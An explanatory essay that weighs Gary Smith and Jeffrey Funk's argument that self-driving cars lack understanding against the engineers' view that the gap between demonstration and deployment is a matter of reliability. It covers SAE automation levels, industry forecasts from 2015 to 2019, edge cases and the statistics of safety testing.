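# Gary Smith on self-driving cars and the gap between demonstration and deployment

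## The promises of driverless cars and the two economists who doubted them

A self-driving car uses software instead of a human driver to steer, brake, accelerate and watch the road. Experiments go back to the 1930s, but the present effort grew out of a series of races that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held in the 2000s. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) recounts the slow start. In 2004 none of the 15 entries finished a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered about seven miles. A Stanford team won the rerun a year later. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a 60-mile urban course where the cars had to obey traffic laws, and in 2009 members of the Stanford team went to work for Google, whose self-driving project later became the company Waymo.

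Between 2015 and 2019, the heads of Tesla, Ford and Lyft, among others, told the public that cars with no human driver were between one and five years away. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College in California, has argued in several essays, some written with Jeffrey Funk, that these promises came far too early, and that the trouble such cars have with unforeseen events shows that AI does not understand the world. The rival view is that the cars are late because a reliable everyday service is much harder to achieve than a good demonstration, and that engineers can close this gap without giving the cars any general understanding. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what the promoters promised, which varied a lot.

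### Smith and Funk

Smith works on statistics and finance, and much of his research criticizes how other people use data. One paper, on the Baseball Hall of Fame, is about what goes wrong when people search sports records for patterns. His faculty page, Pomona College's *Gary N. Smith*, also lists a finding that the stocks with the most optimistic earnings forecasts typically do worse than those with the most pessimistic ones. In *The AI Delusion* (2018), he argues that the real danger is that people think computers are smarter than they are and so trust them with important decisions. In a later interview, Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, he compares AI stocks to the dot-com bubble, and language models to Nigel Richards, a Scrabble champion who has won French-language titles without knowing what the words mean.

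Funk studies how new technologies emerge and spread, and how investors misjudge them. He wrote his doctorate on the economics of robots during the AI boom of the early 1980s, according to Harriman House's *Jeffrey Funk*, and later worked as a professor, consultant and engineer in the United States, Japan and Singapore. Funk (2019), in *What's Behind Technological Hype*, describes a bubble as a loop in which each rise in price looks like more evidence that prices will keep rising, and the media supply a story to explain it. In a bust, the loop runs in reverse. Harriman House's page for his book *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* lists self-driving vehicles among technology bubbles, along with cryptocurrencies, the metaverse and delivery drones.

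Funk and Smith share a byline at Fast Company. Their author page, Fast Company Middle East's *Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith*, describes Funk as a retired professor of technology management, so "economist" fits him a little loosely. Funk has also written for Salon and ProMarket, and Smith for RealClear. Another outlet, Mind Matters, is run by the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute in Seattle. The center's mission, according to its *About the Center* page, is to explore AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and it wants to help people realise that they are not machines. Funk is a fellow of the institute, according to Harriman House. Mind Matters probably welcomes essays critical of AI, which is a good reason to check their facts elsewhere but not to assume they are wrong. Smith's own complaint, that computers cannot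 tell correlation from causation, does not depend on any premise about human uniqueness.

### The six levels of automation

People have used "autonomous" and "self-driving" for so many different things that SAE International, the engineering society whose scale the industry uses, advises against both words. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving into steering, controlling speed, noticing and responding to what happens on the road, and the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or reaches its limits. The level of automation depends on who or what does each part.

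- **Level 0.** The person does all of it. A car with ordinary cruise control and automatic emergency braking is still at Level 0, because the cruise control does not respond to anything outside the car and the emergency brake acts only for a moment.
- **Level 1.** The system steers or controls speed, but not both. The common case is a family car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle in front.
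- **Level 2.** The system does both at once while the driver watches the road and corrects it. Tesla's Autopilot sat at this level in 2016, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Ford autonomous cars could be available to the public. Eventually* noted.
- **Level 3.** The system does all the driving in certain conditions. The person can stop watching but has to take over promptly on request. Honda leased a small batch of Legend sedans with such a feature, for motorway traffic jams, in Japan from 2021.
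- **Level 4.** The system does all the driving in certain conditions and also handles the fallback, for instance by pulling over. Nobody on board has to be able to drive. Waymo's robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board, are the standard example.
- **Level 5.** The same, without the "certain conditions". Nobody sells or operates such a car.

Those conditions are the system's operating domain (SAE calls it the "operational design domain"), meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its designers meant it to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that keeps to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, but a domain can also cover a whole city without changing the system's level. Driverless airport shuttles, which run on enclosed courses behind barriers, have been at Level 4 for decades. The level alone is therefore a poor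 guide to how hard a system was to engineer. SAE points out that a Level 3 feature for open roads and bad weather has to meet much higher technical demands than the shuttle does.

Under SAE's definition, a Level 5 system must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. The car may stop for a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice, as a person would, and it still counts as Level 5 if it is confined to the United States for legal or business reasons. But it does not qualify if its maker excludes night, ordinary snow or country lanes because the software handles them badly.

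A company at Level 4 can choose the conditions its cars drive in. It can start with wide, sunny streets, map them closely, and add the next district when it is ready. Level 5 removes that choice. SAE also justifies the distinction from the passenger's side. It says that only Level 5 does everything for somebody who cannot drive that a car does for somebody who can, so it is incorrect to call a slow city-centre shuttle "full automation". A sceptic can therefore truthfully say that full autonomy (Level 5) has not arrived in the same week that a company truthfully says its cars drive themselves (Level 4), and a fair amount of the later argument has this form.

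The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the car to do, and SAE holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype designed for Level 4 is a Level 4 vehicle even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. A buyer therefore can't tell from the label "Level 4-capable" how often the car fails.

SAE also allows remote assistance at Level 4, in which a person elsewhere advises a car that cannot determine how to proceed, as long as the car still does the driving. In one SAE example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead. A car that depends on a remote person to take over the driving whenever it fails is at Level 3.

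### Edge cases

The empty bag is a small example of an edge case, or "corner case", which is a rare or unforeseen road situation that a system's design or training data did not cover well. The troublesome cases occur inside the system's operating domain, when the car is already on the road and has to respond. Snow is not an edge case for a robotaxi whose domain excludes it, since the operator can keep the car in the depot.

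In *How a driverless car sees the road*, a TED talk of March 2015, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, showed one of its cars encountering a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in circles on a road in Mountain View, California. Driving handbooks don't cover this situation, but the car slowed down and got past safely. It didn't have to identify the duck or the reason for the chase, because a cautious default was enough. Urmson described the same default for a pedestrian who may or may not step off the kerb, with the car slowing down and taking a better look before reacting. A central question in the dispute is whether such defaults are enough for nearly everything that can happen on a road.

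Urmson also did a rough calculation showing that a self-driving car would often meet rare situations. American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or around 1,000 per mile, so it would make some 100 million decisions over that distance. At that rate, the car would meet a situation that arises once in a million decisions every thousand miles.

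The promoters knew that a demonstration was easier to build than a finished product. In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was asked to respond to George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in a garage in about a month. Musk said Hotz's 2,000 lines of code would not cover "the 8 billion corner cases of earth". He also told Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, "Demoware is easy; production software is hard."

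### What the promoters promised

In the same interview, Musk predicted "complete autonomy in approximately two years". He called this "level 4", meaning the top of the US road-safety regulator's own scale, which then ran from 0 to 4. Korosec's paraphrase, a car that can operate in any condition and on any road, matches Level 5 on SAE's scale, so Musk's term is easy to misread. He added that regulators would need at least another year and that the car would have to be less likely than a person to crash. Only 15 months earlier, his estimate had been five or six years. He also thought that driving required no deep intelligence and likened cars to complicated elevators, a view very far from Smith's.

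In January 2016 Musk went further, tweeting that in about two years "summon should work anywhere connected by land & not blocked by borders" (Fortune, 2016). Summon is the Tesla feature that brings a parked car to its owner, and Musk's example was an owner in Los Angeles with a car in New York. This amounts to Level 5, since a car that crosses a continent by itself has to handle whatever roads are on the way. Later that year Tesla released a video of a Model X that seemed to drive itself. Rinehart reports that a former Tesla engineer has since testified to helping stage the video with Musk's full knowledge, and that the car crashed. Deployment means that a system does a task routinely for the public. A demonstration only has to show that the system can do the task, and this video did not show that.

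Urmson's statement, nine months before Musk's interview, was much milder. He said the date was hard to predict, then showed a picture of his two sons. The elder was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and Urmson said his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". The audience laughed, but MyJoyOnline reported theramark as a drive to make the technology standard on the roads within five years. Urmson didn't specify a level of automation. The project's post about the talk, *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (Waymo, 2015), described a vehicle that can "take anyone from point A to point B". That sounds like Level 5, though a good Level 4 service around the family home might also have meant the boy didn't need a licence.

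Ford made the most precise promise. In a press release of 16 August 2016, reprinted in full in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), the company said it meant to put a "fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" into commercial service by 2021, in large numbers. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would work in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. Los Angeles Times' *In race to get driverless cars on the road, Ford speeds ahead* (2016) reported from the launch that sales to individual drivers would come an indeterminate number of years later. In January 2017 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, told an interviewer that passengers would not have to control the car "in a predefined area" (Fortune, 2017), a phrase that amounts to an operating domain.

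A month after Ford's release, John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder and president, published a long essay on the future of transport. He predicted that "a fully autonomous fleet of cars" would handle most of Lyft's rides nationwide within five years, as quoted in International Business Times' *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*. According to Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Lyft's President Says Car Ownership Will 'All But End' in U.S. Cities*, he also predicted that by 2025 private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities and Lyft would have no human drivers. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) instead gives ten years for the end of human drivers at Lyft. It also lists Zimmer's earlier milestones, which were fixed routes as early as 2017 and changeable routes at under 25 miles per hour from 2018.

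Lyft kept repeating the five-year claim. In company slides, Castor put it beside the words "Introducing Level5", a reference to Lyft's self-driving division. Despite the division's name, the plan needed only Level 4. In the same slides, Lyft promised to send driverless cars only when it had the highest confidence in the route and conditions, and to leave other trips to human drivers. The plan was demanding because the operating domain would have had to cover most of Lyft's rides in the country.

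As Rinehart describes it, General Motors announced a plan in January 2018 to mass-produce driverless cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019. A car without these controls must be at least Level 4, because nobody inside can take over.

Musk made his largest promise in April 2019, at an event for Tesla investors. "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis," he said, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* reported that owners would add their cars to a ride-sharing app and Tesla would take 25 to 30 percent of the revenue. The cars would drive with no human inside, according to Transport Topics' *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla’s Costly New Calling*. Musk expected regulators to approve them in some places in 2020, but not everywhere.

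| Speaker | Date | Claim | SAE level implied | Deadline | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | Hope that his elder son would need no driving licence | Unstated; 4 or 5 | About September 2019 | Urmson |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | 5 | About the end of 2017 | Korosec |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | January 2016 | A car in New York can come to its owner in Los Angeles | 5 | About January 2018 | Fortune |
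| Ford | August 2016 | High-volume car with no wheel or pedals in a ride service | 4 (stated) | 2021 | Electrek |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 4, over a very wide domain | 2021 | International Business Times |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 4, across those cities | 2025 | Kokalitcheva |
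| General Motors | January 2018 | Mass production of cars with no wheel or pedals | At least 4 | 2019 | Rinehart |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | At least 4; no domain named | 2020 | Inverse |

Ford's and Musk's forecasts were not unusual for the time. Rinehart lists Baidu, Toyota and Honda as all promising self-driving cars by 2020, and Business Insider as projecting 10 million of them on the roads by then. Ford could have kept its promise with a large fleet in a few well-chosen cities, whereas Musk's promises in 2015 and 2016 required cars that could drive themselves on any road.

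## Smith and Funk's case: driving needs an understanding that AI lacks

Smith and Funk discuss driverless cars most fully in "Why A.I. Moonshots Miss", which Slate ran under both their names on 4 May 2021, according to Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost*. The Wire Science reprinted the full text. The essay is about moonshots, their word for wildly ambitious projects with little chance of a quick payoff, and it gives self-driving cars only a few sentences. Its other examples include IBM's Watson in medicine and an attempt to simulate a human brain.

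### Moonshots and niches

Funk and Smith begin with forecasts that failed. In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM predicted perfect translation programs within three to five years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a psychologist and later a Nobel laureate, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade. The European Union pledged $1.3 billion to his project, which Funk and Smith say failed in 2015.

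The list shows that people in AI tend to promise too much too soon, but it is weaker evidence about any particular technology, because a technology can arrive late and still work. One of the essay's own examples has since succeeded. Funk and Smith quoted a structural biologist who called "laughable" the claim that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had solved protein folding. DeepMind released its code that summer, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

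The evidence on cars is mostly financial. Funk and Smith write that by late 2018 it was becoming clear that the problem was much harder than people had thought. In 2020 a run of layoffs, bankruptcies, revaluations and cheap sales began at Zoox, Ike, Kodiak Robotics, Lyft, Uber and Velodyne. Uber had for years called self-driving cars the key to its future profits, but it sold its self-driving unit late that year. These events show that investors had paid too much, but they are weaker evidence of why the cars weren't ready, and few people wanted a shared ride during the pandemic that year. At least one of the companies has recovered, since Tech Brew (2026) names Zoox alongside Waymo as expanding to new markets.

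Funk and Smith also cite an MIT task force, which concluded in mid-2020 that fully driverless systems would take at least a decade to deploy over large areas. That decade has not yet passed. The estimate also concerns only timing, and even someone who thought the cars needed no understanding could have made it.

Two of the essay's cost figures bear on the gap between demonstration and deployment. One is a rule of thumb from MIT Sloan Management Review that every dollar spent developing an algorithm requires another $100 to deploy and support it. The other is from the 2020 *State of AI Report*, in which the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth wrote that cutting the error rate in image recognition from 11.5% to 1% would cost over "one hundred billion billion dollars", about a million times the world's annual output. They attached the condition "without major new research breakthroughs",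 so their figure shows only that nobody could reach 1% by spending more on the methods of 2020.

Funk and Smith argue in the essay that successful technologies usually begin in a niche and spread over decades as price and performance improve. Transistors were first used in hearing aids and radios, LEDs in calculators and dashboards, and solar cells in satellites. Self-driving vehicles already worked in mining camps, large factories, industrial parks, theme parks, golf clubs and university campuses. Funk and Smith advised companies to get such limited uses right before moving to busy public roads, with their "plethora of unforeseen hazards". They said a robotaxi that could work in every location and any weather, which is roughly Level 5, was elusive.

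This is a milder position than the essay's title suggests. A mine and a well-mapped city district are both operating domains, but much more can happen in the city. Funk and Smith's advice to start in a small domain and widen it is therefore a form of Level 4, though they would have kept the cars away from busy streets for much longer. Their advice also has a drawback that they don't discuss. A vehicle that only drives around a golf club never encounters the jaywalkers and double-parked vans that its developers would need to learn from.

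### The 2024 essays

Smith, writing alone, returned to cars in April 2024 in *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust*, published in Mind Matters. He was disputing Musk's new forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and he used cars to show that Musk had been too optimistic before. In 2016 Musk had said that every Tesla leaving the factory had the hardware for Level 5. Smith wrote that Level 5 "continues to be predicted but is not close to being realized". He was right about Level 5, but he did not mention Level 4, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides.

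The same essay has Smith's best illustration of what he means by understanding. An image-recognition program might train on thousands or millions of pictures of children's wagons and still mislabel one in a different colour or material, or one seen from an unusual angle. A child needs to see only a handful to grasp that a wagon is a box with four wheels and a handle, and a child who sees two wheels on one side expects two more on the other. People also know that a wagon makes it easier to move a dozen bricks, even if they have never seen bricks in one, and that sitting in a wagon at the top of a hill could be exciting and dangerous. Smith concludes that finding statistical patterns in pixels is fundamentally different from making sense of the world. He offers the wagon as a thought experiment and cites no test in which a program failed on one.

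Funk makes a different argument in Mind Matters' *AI's Illusion of Rapid Progress*, also from April 2024, which he wrote alone. He thinks many AI systems are only 95% finished and appear to work because people in the background do the other 5%. His main example is Amazon's "Just Walk Out", which let shoppers take goods and leave without queuing. He quotes a report that over 1,000 people in India checked what shoppers had taken, partly by reviewing transactions by hand, and says Amazon was abandoning the system because it didn't work properly. (Amazon disputed such accounts and said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the software.) Funk also cites Presto Voice, a drive-through ordering service that needed workers in the Philippines to help with over 70% of its orders.

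Funk calls self-driving vehicles "the obvious example" of the same thing because, he says, remote workers control many of them. He names no company and gives no number, and he does not distinguish control from remote assistance, where a person only advises the car. He also does not explain what the 95% is a percentage of. Trips, miles and decisions would give different figures. Presto's system handled fewer than 30% of orders without help, so it was far from 95% finished.

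Still, Funk is right to ask how long such systems will take to get from 95% to 99.99%. That means cutting failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a 500-fold improvement. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that carmakers have learned that the bar is "closer to 99.997%", or three failures in 100,000. Funk expects the last few percentage points to take about as long as the first 95%. This argument about reliability is close to what the engineers themselves think, and it does not assume that driving requires understanding. It also implies that someone will eventually reach the required reliability.

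In June 2024 Smith, again writing alone, published *AI Is Still a Delusion* in Mind Matters. It does not mention cars, but it explains what he thinks is wrong with the method. He borrows the term "curve fitting" from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, and argues that computers cannot tell a coincidental pattern from a causal one. In one of his examples, a company's software for screening job applicants found that several good programmers often visited a Japanese manga site, and so rated other visitors as likely to be good programmers. The company's chief scientist conceded that the link wasn't causal. She also said that the algorithm kept changing its variables as correlations came and went. Smith takes this as a sign that the correlations were worth little, since he argues that causal relationships would have persisted.

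Smith makes this complaint throughout his books. In *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020), he and the statistician Jay Cordes argue that people naturally assume patterns mean something, while AI cannot grasp what any pattern means, according to the summary in Mind Matters' *Gary Smith*. One of their examples is a claim that Google searches for the word "debt" predict stock prices. The driving equivalent would be a program that associates yellow and black with school buses, which works well until those colours appear on something else.

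Smith's latest known statement on self-driving is his remark about Level 5 from April 2024, and he seems to have written little or nothing about cars since. In December 2024 he and Funk published Mind Matters' *The Promise of Artificial General Intelligence is Evaporating*, which applies the same argument to chatbots. Smith's January 2026 essay, Mind Matters' *Computer Intelligence Versus Human Intelligence*, is about two old programs, ELIZA and BACON. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that many users credited with human-like intelligence. BACON, from the 1980s, "rediscovered" laws of physics after its creators had specified which variables mattered, and Smith objects that people had already done the hard part. This resembles Funk's point about hidden workers, but Smith does not apply it to driving. Funk wrote that same month, in Mind Matters' *Why isn’t the AI bubble ‘Common Knowledge’ and Pop?*,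 that he counts himself among those who consider AI the biggest financial bubble of all time. A June 2026 podcast with Smith, Mind Matters' *Mind Over Models*, is also about hype and bubbles.

### The argument step by step

None of these essays sets out the whole argument about driving in one place. Pieced together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Image-recognition programs learn to match patterns of pixels to labels.
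2. Matching patterns is not the same as understanding what the labelled things are.
3. Public roads keep producing events that the learned patterns don't cover.
4. A driver has to understand such an event in order to handle it safely.
5. So a car can do well in a demonstration, where events are familiar, and still fail as a service that has to work everywhere.

Funk and Smith use an example in the 2021 essay to show that programs match pixels without understanding. A leading program of the day classified a picture of black and yellow stripes as a school bus with 99% confidence, even though the picture had no wheels, doors or windscreen. Funk and Smith don't name the study, but it is almost certainly *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, which first appeared in December 2014. The researchers' software made random changes to a picture, kept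 the ones that raised the network's confidence in its answer, and repeated this many times until that confidence was nearly 100%.

The study is good evidence that a network of that time could rely on colour and texture and ignore a bus's structure. But the researchers had searched for images that would fool the network, so the result doesn't show how often the network would have failed on ordinary photographs, let alone on a road. The study was also more than six years old when the Slate essay appeared, and the essay doesn't give its date.

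Machine vision has changed a lot since then. Models trained on pictures and text together can describe a street scene and answer questions about a vehicle's doors or wheels. Many driving systems also use radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a flat striped board doesn't have the shape of a bus to those sensors. Researchers can still craft images that fool modern networks, but the striped picture is too dated to show much about what a robotaxi can recognise in 2026.

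The claim that roads keep producing unfamiliar events is much easier to defend, and others have argued for it more fully than Smith and Funk do. Edge cases are central to the argument against driverless cars made by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he argues that the more complicated a domain is, the more unanticipated outliers it tends to contain. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains the problem in terms of training data. If a company has collected driving data only on sunny days, a rainy day is "out-of-distribution", meaning that its statistics differ from those the system learned. Engineers can deal with rain by driving in it, but they can't do the same for events nobody has thought of, and the post calls edge cases a problem "that is never going away".

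However, Tech Brew reports that many of the robotaxi incidents that make headlines involve situations too common to count as edge cases, such as Waymo's cars having problems navigating around school buses. Smith could reasonably reply that a person who knows what a school bus is for needs very little practice with one, and an engineer that common failures are the easiest to find and fix.

The remaining idea is that safe handling requires understanding, and the essays offer very little support for it. The wagon is probably their best example. A driver who notices an empty wagon at the top of a sloping driveway may slow down before it starts to roll, because the driver knows what wagons do on slopes. A car that tracks every moving object will brake only once the wagon moves. It may still stop in time without understanding what a wagon is, much as Google's car got past the woman chasing a duck.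 Smith and Funk provide no data on how often the driver's extra second or two of warning prevents a crash.

### Three claims in one

Smith and Funk conflate three claims that need quite different evidence: that the timetables were wrong, that present methods can't reach Level 5, and that the cars' failure shows a lack of understanding.

They support the claim about timetables well. Several of the promised dates had passed by the time Smith and Funk wrote, and the financial troubles of 2020 are what one would expect if companies had planned around deadlines they couldn't meet. This claim would hold even if every car on the road were driverless by 2030.

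The essays offer little evidence on whether present methods can reach Level 5. The closest they come is Benaich and Hogarth's cost estimate, which is about labelling images and assumes no breakthroughs. Smith and Funk also hedge. They allowed in 2021 that computers "may someday rival human intelligence", and they recommended that self-driving vehicles spread gradually from niches, as other technologies had. Mind Matters goes further in a blurb on its topic page *Self-Driving Cars*, praising Waymo for choosing Level 4, "an engineering problem", over Level 5, "a philosophical problem". But SAE defines Level 5 entirely by what the car can do and where, without mentioning understanding. Someone who thinks the problem is philosophical has to show that no amount of engineering could produce that behaviour, and the essays contain no such argument.

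Smith cares most about the claim that AI lacks understanding, but he offers almost no evidence for it from driving. His evidence comes from other kinds of program, such as image classifiers, hiring software and chatbots. Neither he nor Funk examines a crash or a stranded robotaxi to see whether the car failed because it didn't understand something. A lack of understanding would explain why the cars are late, but so would the need to spend $100 on deployment for each dollar spent on development, or the long work of getting from 95% to 99.99%.

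It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the claim. In an interview about the December 2024 essay, Mind Matters' *The Hype and Limitations of Generative AI*, Smith describes asking OpenAI's o1 model how a man and a goat with a boat could cross a river. It gave a long, muddled answer in which a pig took the boat across. When a model gets the classic version of the puzzle right, Smith says it has seen the answer before, and when companies fix mistakes he calls it "just human people coming in and correcting their mistakes". He can therefore treat wrong answers as proof that a model lacks understanding while attributing right ones to memory or human corrections. Smith's altered puzzles are a fair response to this problem, because they test cases the model hasn't seen. Current models handle such questions easily, but the same kind of test works for cars. If cars dealt safely with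 a large number of events unlike anything in their training, that would count against him.

He could still answer that such cars don't really understand anything, which might be true but would no longer matter much to a passenger. Funk and Smith's 2021 essay draws a comparison with the Scrabble champion Nigel Richards, who couldn't have held a conversation in French but memorised the 386,000 words he needed and won the French-language championship twice. Smith and Funk assume that driving on public roads is more like the conversation than the Scrabble, and their case against Level 5 depends on that assumption.

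## The rival explanation: the gap is a matter of reliability

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars around 2014. It drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was still "nowhere near done". He blamed a large gap between demo and product, which he expects wherever failures have serious consequences. His explanation doesn't depend on whether a car understands anything.

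### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work of closing the gap a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth, and he says every nine takes the same amount of work. If a product needs five nines, a team with a 90% demo has done only a fifth of the job. By his rough count, Tesla's team got through two or three nines in his five years there, or about two years for each.

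This rule is more pessimistic than Funk's guess that going from 95% to 99.99% takes about as long as reaching 95% did. In Karpathy's terms, 95% is 1.3 nines and 99.99% is four, so the remaining work is about twice what the team has already done.

Karpathy offered no measurements for his rule and, like Funk with his 95%, didn't say what he was counting. But the rule can explain why so many deadlines slipped. An executive who took a perfect ride in 2015 and concluded that most of the work was done would have been wrong by years, even if the engineers' methods were entirely sound. Karpathy's explanation and Smith's lead to different predictions. If cars need an understanding that they lack, they should stop gaining nines at some point, however much work goes in. Karpathy expects the nines to keep coming slowly.

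### What a faultless drive proves

Reliability is also slow to prove. Suppose a prototype drives 250 miles without a fault (an illustration, not Smith's example) and has the same small chance *p* of failing on every mile. The chance of a clean run over *n* miles is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that would give a clean run only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is close to 3/*n* when it is small, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 250 miles, the limit is one failure in about 83 miles, a distance the average American motorist covers in two or three days.

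In 2016 RAND, a US research institute, applied the same kind of reasoning to deaths. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would have to run driverless cars for 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

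Both calculations assume that every mile is independent and equally risky, that the test miles resemble the ones the service will drive, and that the software stays the same throughout. Real testing violates all three assumptions, since companies choose their demonstration routes and keep updating their software. The calculations also assume no failures during testing, and a single death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. "Failure" means any fault in the 250-mile example but a death in RAND's, so the two results can't be compared directly.

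In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), said the company's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. So in 2016 nobody could have used road deaths to show that a driverless car was as safe as a human driver, even if one had been.

### How a Level 4 service handles edge cases

A company running a Level 4 service can reduce the number of strange events that its cars meet, and make the rest less dangerous.

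Developers can start by limiting the operating domain, the conditions in which a car drives itself. In December 2022 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, asked California's regulator to let its driverless cars run at up to 35 miles per hour and at all hours, beginning with 100 cars (Cruise, 2022). Cruise said it had proved the cars in simple environments first and was gradually adding scale and complexity. A speed limit helps with every kind of edge case. A car needs about a quarter of the braking distance at 35 miles per hour that it needs at 70, so a late or mistaken identification does less harm.

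Next, the company maps the streets in detail. The software can then compare what the sensors detect with a stored record of kerbs, lanes and signals, and concentrate on whatever has moved or changed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks watched this happen in San Francisco, where Waymo and Cruise spent years driving with staff on board to collect data and map the city. He saw their cars every time he left his house, but never on his own block, where driving is very difficult even for humans.

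The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar because these sensors fail in different conditions. Glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. Lidar can measure the distance to an object that the software can't identify, so the car can brake for a mattress in its lane without recognizing it.

Engineers also rehearse unusual events in simulation, where they can replay one odd encounter many times with a faster pedestrian, a wetter road or a later reaction. Peña describes 12 methods that Waymo uses to judge whether its system is ready, including simulation and driving on test tracks and public roads. Waymo applies them to a particular operating domain and number of miles, and a board of three executives makes the final decision.

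If the software still has no high-confidence plan, the car slows down, stops or pulls over, the kind of cautious default that got Google's car past the duck. Engineers call the safe state it reaches a "minimal risk condition". Stopping works less well on a fast road with no shoulder, or when the stopped car blocks an ambulance. When the software can't determine how to proceed, the car requests remote assistance.

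### Why edge cases never run out

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that companies will ever run out of edge cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no jackpot winner, because the odds are about one in 292 million. Similarly, any given kind of rare road event is probably missing from the training data, but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

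Many edge cases are made up of ordinary things. Koopman's example is a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The training data surely contain people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are combined, and the number of combinations is practically infinite. As Waymo spread to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

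Koopman also describes an encounter he had that is better evidence for Smith than the wagon. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and might have driven between them. Something felt wrong, so he slowed down. Then he noticed the dog was standing on its hind legs, and worked out it was straining against a leash he couldn't see. He needed to know about dogs and leashes to work that out. But he had already slowed down by then, and a car that only classified the scene as unusual could have slowed down too.

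Software has trouble recognizing that a scene is odd, though. Koopman says machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, as with the network that classified stripes as a school bus with 99% confidence. He thinks the useful question is whether companies can catch enough edge cases for the public to accept the remaining risk. He says that is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all.

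### What newer driving models add

Collecting more miles is a very inefficient way to deal with rare events. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses a simple model in which the *i*th most common situation occurs with a probability proportional to *i*^−β, where β is greater than 1. Mobileye derives a learning exponent of (β − 1)/2β, which is 0.1 when β is 1.25. If the exponent has its usual meaning, error is proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.1. Halving the error then takes about 1,000 times as much data, and an extra nine takes 10 billion times as much. If this model is roughly right, each nine can take equal work, as Karpathy says, only if the progress comes from better methods and better-chosen data.

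Developers now use generative AI to look for important failures. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents two tools, Meteor and Genario, which combine generative AI with semantic reasoning to identify rare failures and turn them into targeted training. Koopman expects artificial training data to help but not to be enough. Other developers have built reasoning into the driving model itself. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, published in late 2025, produces a short written chain of causes along with its planned path.

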